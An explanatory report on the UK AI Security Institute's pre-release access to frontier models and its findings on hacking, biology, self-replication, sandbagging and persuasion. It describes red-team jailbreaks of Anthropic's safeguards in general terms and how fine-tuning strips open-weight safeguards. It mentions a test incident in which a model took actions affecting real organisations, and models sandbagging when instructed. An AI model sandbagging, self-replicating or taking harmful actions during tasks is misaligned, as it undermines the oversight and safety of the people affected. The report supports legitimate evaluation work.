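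Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China have all released open-weight models, but ministers have not said whether the institute asked any of the four for a model in 2025 or 2026, so they can't be counted as refusals. Mistral was a party to the Bletchley statement. The three Chinese companies did not join it and were not among the original signatories at Seoul, so they had made no promise at either summit.

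*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported Anthropic's decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, but that decision is on the public record.

### Why early access matters more for open-weight models

If the institute finds a jailbreak a week after a closed model launches, the developer can add a filter, restrict the model or withdraw it for every customer at once, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. An open-weight developer can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. The developer can therefore fix an open-weight model for everyone only before publishing the weights.

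Without the developer's cooperation, the institute gets an open-weight model only when it is released to the public, including people who want to misuse it. Having the weights lets the institute study the model more closely than it can study closed models, but it can do less to change a model that has already been released. Its findings can still help the government and companies prepare, for example by showing which kinds of cyberattack have become easier.

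The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese developers were producing more and more open models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. Legal powers might not help much with these models. Narayan had told the committee in July that Britain has no statutory reach over openly released Chinese models, and must therefore become more resilient as well as test models.

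### Why outsiders cannot count refusals

The government doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a refusal rate, which are how many models the institute asked for and how many it got in time. Instead, it publishes a running total of tests, such as the "over 30 models" in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Like the institute's earlier totals, this one combines tests from before and after release, and it leaves out requests that failed.

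Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Disclosing a request for an unreleased model can reveal that the model exists, which is commercially valuable information, and a list of tests might show attackers what the government is worried about. But the commercial reason mostly disappears once the model is on sale. The government could then publish only the dates on which the institute requested the model, the institute received it and the developer released it.

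Ministers also apply their rule unevenly. In January 2026 Narayan would not say whether Anthropic had provided its latest model before release, but in May he volunteered to the Commons that the institute had engaged with the company before it deployed Mythos. Governments like to announce good news, and this one also has a practical reason not to publicise bad news. Narayan described access to the models as a "very tenuous ability", which rests on the institute's expertise and not on any law. If the institute named a company that had refused it access, that company might refuse again, and other developers might become warier of working with it.

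Many refusals would be hard to recognise. A company can agree to give access and then deliver the model two days before launch, or hand over an early version that differs from the one it sells. It can also classify the release as experimental, as Google did. The institute may stop asking companies that it expects to refuse, and those cases would not be counted as refusals.

Parliament has had little more success than the press in finding out. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. The date the institute eventually proposed fell in the party conference recess, when the MPs were unavailable.

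## What happened when the US government asked companies to hold models back?

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The Telegraph reported in October that the White House had dropped the request. The only model the institute certainly missed in that period was Claude Mythos 5.1. The disputes over Gemini and Llama had been about whether a company wanted to share its model, but this time the obstacle was a government's request to a company that had shared its models before.

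### The export order of June 2026

At the start of the summer, the British government was the only one besides the American government known to have direct access to Anthropic's original Mythos model, according to PoliticsHome.

On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

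Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, posted on X the same day that his colleagues had jailbroken Fable 5 "within a few hours of access" and had then spent two more days extending the attack. The institute must therefore have had the model before launch, even if only for a few days.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. Nobody has published an exemption for the institute. The loss of access may partly explain why an MP complained in July that the institute had only interim results for the two models.

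The jailbreak evidence behind the order seems more likely to have come from Amazon than from the institute. Anthropic said that officials had given it "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, and that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Wheatley reported a belief that the jailbreak was the one Davies had described, which would mean the institute had contributed to the order by accident. But Davies had made his claim in writing, and he claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, whereas Anthropic described the reported one as narrow and non-universal.

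Even so, if a developer suspects that a British test result might lead American officials to shut down its product, it has a new reason to keep the institute away, or at least to ask it to publish less.

Anthropic objected to the order but complied. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). They argued that the models were not uniquely good at hacking and that the order deprived defenders of useful tools. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to the technology site tbreak, which cited Anthropic's product page.

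The institute also regained access to Mythos 5. It tested the model in July and published a report on 4 August about an incident during those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the testers had a version without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5, so the June order did not permanently reduce the depth of their access.

### The White House starts choosing who gets new models

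While the order was still in force, the White House's cyber and science offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

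Such requests had little legal basis. At the start of June, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting advanced models for up to a month before release, but it made participation voluntary and ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. OpenAI executives told reporters in late June that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

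In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously chosen their own early partners (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A US official disputed the report, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*).

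The official may have been formally right, but the companies could not lightly refuse the request, because only three months earlier they had seen the same government take two products off the market with one order.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The announcement did not mention the institute.

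The Financial Times reported the following week that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, although similar American organisations had received the model. ITPro mentioned fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling Jones only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

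Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so the institute still had some access to it. From 1 September its staff could use Fable 5.1 like any customer and try to break its safeguards. They could not measure what the model could do without those safeguards, because Fable 5.1 routes requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and advanced biology to weaker models. Those are the abilities the institute most wants to measure, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

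Before launch, Anthropic commissioned two other outside organisations, which it did not name, to test the safeguards, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. The public therefore did not have to rely only on Anthropic's word, but no British official could check the results.

Three more models followed on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

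Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the three models of 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit. The public evidence does not establish either point. All three models were already out when Politico published, and no public statement shows whether the institute had received any of them earlier. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Stan names as withheld.

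### The reasons each side gave

A senior US official told Politico that the government made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because if American agencies see it first, they can repair their own systems before more people have a tool for attacking them.

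The same official also gave a reason unrelated to security: "Because they're American companies". A model can go to allies once a security review ends, but an argument from nationality applies to every future model, with no natural end. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

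The security argument is also weaker against the institute than against most foreign users, because the institute is part of an allied government and its staff had already handled Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. Their July tests went wrong when the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. American officials could have cited that as a reason for caution, but there is no sign in the published accounts of the request that they did.

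The companies gave no reasons of their own. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Kommersant's summary of Politico's reporting, neither company objected.

British ministers avoided a public quarrel. Narayan reportedly lobbied in private, and his department's only quoted statement praised its cooperation with industry. The two governments did disagree openly about regulation. Andy Burnham promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

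### Was this the policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior official also told Politico that reviewing models first had "been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but the record from June to September makes this claim hard to believe. If it was true, the September request was routine and Britain had no particular reason to feel slighted.

Davies's post shows that the institute had Fable 5 before its launch in June. American officials probably hadn't finished their own review by then, because three days after launch they ordered foreigners off the model, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had already checked it. Later that month OpenAI's executives said that there was no framework. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that on 4 August the administration was still meeting technology companies to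 finalise the review process, which was to cover only closed models. The policy can't have covered every new frontier model before then, and the official must have been describing a practice only a few weeks old.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", according to Jones, yet the institute tested the model in its launch week. That is hard to reconcile with a rule keeping powerful new models from British testers, because Astra should have been one of the first models it covered.

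Three explanations would reconcile the two. American officials might have reviewed Astra before the institute received it, in which case the policy was working as the official described. The institute might have started only after the public launch, when it needed nobody's permission. Or the White House might have applied the policy to Anthropic and not yet to OpenAI, perhaps because of the June dispute or because Mythos 5.1 came with looser safeguards. The dates of the American review and the British test would show which explanation is right, but neither government has released them.

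### How long did the gap last?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, and the request must have started before Politico's report.

Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September gives 40 days. This is the better figure for how long the institute went without a model it would normally have received, but it has a weakness too. It relies on the assumption that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 resulted from the White House request, and nobody has published the date of that request.

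Butcher and Kommersant both wrote that the request had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, and Kommersant dated the American decision to late September. But Anthropic had already restricted the model on 1 September, so the date and the explanation cannot both be right. Either the White House made its request in August or earlier, or Anthropic restricted the model for another reason, such as an earlier and narrower agreement with the government about who could have Mythos. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government is consistent with either explanation.

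The length of the gap is a poor measure of the harm, because 40 days without any releases would have affected the institute little. This gap included at least five releases in three weeks, counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one. The institute missed testing one before launch, tested another in its launch week, and has not disclosed what happened with the other three.

The institute's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 shows that its access to Anthropic's models resumed. There is no published British test of Mythos 5.1. The institute's October report on its July incident includes results for Claude models newer than Mythos 5, so it had not fallen entirely behind on Anthropic's work.

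### What brought the reversal?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, credited "behind-the-scenes lobbying" by Narayan. Butcher also listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September, so it is unclear whether the White House ever made the same request to Google.

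Reuters repeated the news but did not confirm it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Some of the main claims in this episode are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Anthropic, in public |
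| Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations | Anthropic, in public |
| The institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | Henry de Zoete |
| The White House asked companies to hold new models back | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of them a senior US official, and an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports; Anthropic declined to comment |
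| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph; the later test of Mythos 5.2 fits |
| Narayan's lobbying brought the reversal about | The Telegraph |

The request is fairly well established, since officials of both governments confirmed it and neither government is known to have denied it. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. The reversal probably happened too, because Anthropic is unlikely to have supplied Mythos 5.2 before release against the wishes of a government that had shut down its products in June.

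The evidence for why the reversal happened is much weaker. Ministers stood to benefit from the story that a British minister had won the argument, which appeared the day before Narayan gave a major speech on AI security. Other explanations also fit the timing. American agencies may have finished their reviews, which would have ended the delay without lobbying. The administration was also becoming more willing to supervise AI companies. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. British lobbying may have helped, but there is not enough public evidence to separate its effect from that of the other possible causes.

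### When a willing company cannot share

Anthropic seems to have been willing to work with the institute throughout. If it had wanted to end the relationship, it would not have supplied Mythos 5.2 soon after the reversal. It might still have had private reasons for holding back Mythos 5.1, including irritation at the publicity about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

Pre-release testing therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all American or American-owned, so one US government decision can affect all three, whereas the institute can still work with the others if a single company refuses.

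The US government can hold models back by export order or by informal request. An export order like the one in June makes it illegal to share a model with British testers, so if a British law demanded the same model, the company would have to break one country's law. Companies can legally refuse an informal request, but those that received one in September reportedly agreed to it.

Narayan had told MPs in July that Britain's access depended on the institute's expertise. Developers have reason to value that expertise, but it matters less to an American official who wants American agencies to see a model first. The institute can also try to be useful to those agencies, but they have their own testers.

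Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute "can no longer take privileged access for granted" and should develop work that depends less on it. They suggested that it help set the requirements for British firms that test AI systems for critical infrastructure, and lead research on problems such as identifying and tracing the actions of AI agents. The institute could continue this work after another request from the White House, but the work would not enable it to warn ministers about a dangerous new model before its release, which is the job the government created it to do.

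## What has the institute found out about frontier models?

The institute has found that AI models' hacking skills are growing faster than it first estimated, and that the best models now outscore scientists with PhDs on its written questions about biology and chemistry. Its researchers have also found that chatbots can be more persuasive than champion debaters. The institute could have learned most of this by testing models after release, so these results are weak evidence for the value of early access. The main exception is its work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

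For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), on 18 December 2025. The report does not name the models in its results, so readers can see how fast the field is moving but can't check any one company's claims. Its aim was to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute planned regular editions but had not announced a second one on its blog by late October 2026.

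### How the institute measures hacking skill

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string. The institute had 47 of these when it used them in the joint tests of 2024, and 96 by mid-2026. It compares models over time on a fixed set of 70. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that set has 18 tasks for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and only eight for experts with more than ten.

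Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. The institute tests whether models can do this in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

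A *time horizon* measures a model's skill by the length of task it can handle. Staff first estimate how long each capture-the-flag task would take a human expert, using timings of real experts for over a third of the tasks and experts' guesses for the rest. They then run the model on the tasks and calculate how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below a chosen level, often 80%. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert that long.

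The institute also changed its scoring between 2024 and 2025, so some of its published figures are not comparable. In the joint tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The Trends Report uses the average success rate over ten attempts, which is a harder standard. The rise in apprentice-level scores from 36% in late 2024 to 50% in 2025 therefore understates the improvement.

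### How fast are hacking skills growing?

In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, they completed 50%, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to the AI Security Institute's Trends Report. Models still struggled with cyber ranges. On one, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

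The results also depend on the software that turns a model into an agent. Staff spent two weeks improving that software, which raised one model's success rate by almost ten percentage points without changing the model. The institute accepts that it may be underestimating what models can do, partly because it doesn't always do this kind of work.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. In May the institute could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

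Part of the revision probably comes from a later starting point. The Trends Report traced task lengths back to early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found the same pattern in its own hacking tests, with a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 but 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The recent rate looks fairly solid because three organisations using different tasks all got between four and six months.

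The institute's tasks are now too easy to measure the full abilities of the newest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once staff lifted the limit on how much text it could process. The institute keeps that limit low, at 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

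The institute did not need early access to find this trend. It plots each model by release date, so a test run a month after release would put the same point on the chart. Its testing gave the public a single scale for comparing several companies' models, which would be hard for a developer that mainly tests its own products to provide.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. About 50 companies got access. The institute published its own results that month and later described the work as pre-deployment testing.

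In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

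In these simulations the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving when the budget ran out, so an attacker with more money might do better.

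These results gave journalists evidence to compare with Anthropic's account. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn used them to argue that the model fell short of the doomsday scenario the company had implied, and called the failure on "Cooling Tower" a possible "reality check".

That reassurance lasted about a month, until the institute reported in May that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Until the May update, the institute's published figures therefore described a weaker model than the one in use, which is the usual drawback of testing an early checkpoint.

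Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Epoch estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The check is only partly independent, because the index includes the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and ranges, and the ranges were among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most. But Mythos Preview also improved sharply on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which the institute did not create.

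Epoch AI was less confident in a second claim, about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure the separate skill of writing code to exploit them. Companies that used the model did report far more flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But those companies also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The institute's tasks can't settle this question either, because they require a model both to find and to exploit a weakness.

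This evaluation depended on Anthropic's permission, because ordinary customers could not buy the model in April. The institute was not the only outside tester. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as effective and cheaper. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have cited a benchmark from Irregular, another private tester, in their documents.

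Anthropic had already told the public that the model was dangerous. The institute added a comparison with rival models and a clear statement of what its tests could not show. But it published some figures only as charts, so Epoch AI had to read the scores off them. Epoch AI also had to leave out the "Cooling Tower" result from May, because the institute gave the number of complete runs but no average.

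### Chemistry and biology

The Trends Report published some of the biology results that the institute had left out of both joint reports in 2024. Its two main question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each contain over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By 2025 the best biology result was 60% above the experts' score, or about 61% of the available marks.

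The institute also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An AI judge marked each one out of ten, and a score below five meant something essential was missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and laboratory staff confirmed a selection of them by experiment. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to assemble them in the correct order.

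Results from human volunteers matter more for judging the danger, because a model that knows a great deal may still be of little use to a novice. In one study, people without expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol compared with those who had only the internet (the published confidence interval, presumably at the usual 95% level, is 2.8 to 7.9). But the report leaves out the underlying success rates. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 40% to 76%, which would be very different levels of risk.

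Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. On lab work, the AI Security Institute reported only that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined.

The depth of the institute's access probably mattered more for this work than its timing, because released models may refuse questions about viruses. A university team could have run many of the harmless questions on released models. Developers also test their own models for biological risk, so the general direction of the findings was already known. The volunteer study was the most useful addition, but outsiders can't repeat it because the institute named no models and withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

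### Can models act on their own?

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed 42%. The institute measures this because a model would need the same ability to work independently in order to escape human control.

Its RepliBench tests measure that danger more directly. They break self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, into smaller tasks such as buying computing power or passing a financial company's identity checks. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, but by summer 2025 two models scored over 60%. Results by type of task ranged from 46% for copying a model onto new machines to 84% for obtaining computing power.

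To replicate in the real world, a model would need to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tests use simplified versions of each step. The institute considered models unlikely to succeed at this at that time. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without instructions.

The institute also looked for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, but the search would have missed a model that sandbagged without showing it in its written reasoning.

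As with hacking, the institute did not need early access to measure these skills. Its comparison of different companies' models added useful information, because a company is less likely than a government to check its rivals' models for signs of self-replication. The comparison is less useful now because the figures stop in 2025 and models have since become much more capable.

### Persuasion

The institute's persuasion research is easier to check than its work on weapons, because the researchers name the models and publish their methods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

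Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. The most successful methods made the model produce a lot of information but also made its claims less accurate. Small open models with this training could rival much larger ones, according to the Trends Report, so a propagandist would not need the best model available.

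In the next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuading. They recruited persuaders ranging from random members of the public to debating champions, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much ratings changed compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

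| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done an average of eight hours of paid research. The team later gave 43 of them a tool for practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The tool narrowed the gap but did not close it.

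Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones, which makes the earlier finding about accuracy more worrying.

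In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation either. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text chat with a stranger, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to do that.

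The institute's findings on how people already use chatbots for politics were less worrying. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and held no more false beliefs afterwards.

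University researchers could have done all of this with ordinary accounts, and several of the authors hold university posts. But the public did learn something new. Nobody, including the developers, had settled whether AI could out-persuade skilled and well-motivated people.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, at least in hacking. Through most of 2025 they were six to ten months behind the best closed models on the institute's cyber tests. By July 2026 the institute put the gap at four to seven months. The Trends Report had given a gap of four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data.

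The lower figure comes from capture-the-flag tasks, where the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher one comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second comparison weaker because it has only a few ranges. It also did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

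Price makes the gap more important. One full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. It sometimes refused a task, but safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again.

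Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. The institute tested the model jointly with CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. The testers didn't need early access, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Results on "The Last Ones" show how quickly the field moved.

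| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | Closed | Chart only | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | Chart only | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | None |
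| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as a closed model five months older. Its one complete run came only three months after the first by any model. But it was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, CAISI reported that the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so a customer could not have reproduced that comparison. An estimate of four to seven months for the gap may therefore be too short for writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview advanced most.

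## Did developers change their models because of the tests?

Anthropic and OpenAI changed the safeguards around their models, but no changes to the models themselves are documented. Both companies have described repairing or redesigning filters and monitoring systems after the institute found ways past them. No developer is publicly known to have delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings.

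### The documented cases

Most of the evidence comes from two posts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post published the next day, confirmed the in-depth access but left the details to the companies' posts. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) describe two later cases.

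| When | What the institute attacked | What the developer changed | Before or after launch? | Did the institute check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Product settings, policy enforcement, classifier training | Not stated for each fix | Yes, and it found them much stronger |
| By September 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers | Patches, better detection, a redesign | Some of each | Testing continued; no verdict published |
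| By February 2026 | Both companies' classifiers | Measures against a new automated attack | After | Testing still under way |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking | "Several updates" | Apparently before | No |

The developers chose what to disclose and had little reason to describe weaknesses they left unfixed, so these cases probably give too favourable a picture. The list is probably incomplete too. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that the team had worked with most of the leading developers, and named OpenAI and Anthropic only as examples. Google DeepMind has given no comparable public account, although the institute has reportedly found major safety gaps in Gemini as well.

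### Three months of attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025 the institute started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks. It continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. OpenAI has not published the number of rounds, but staff from the two organisations met about once a week. OpenAI also built special versions of the system so that the testers could follow up their findings.

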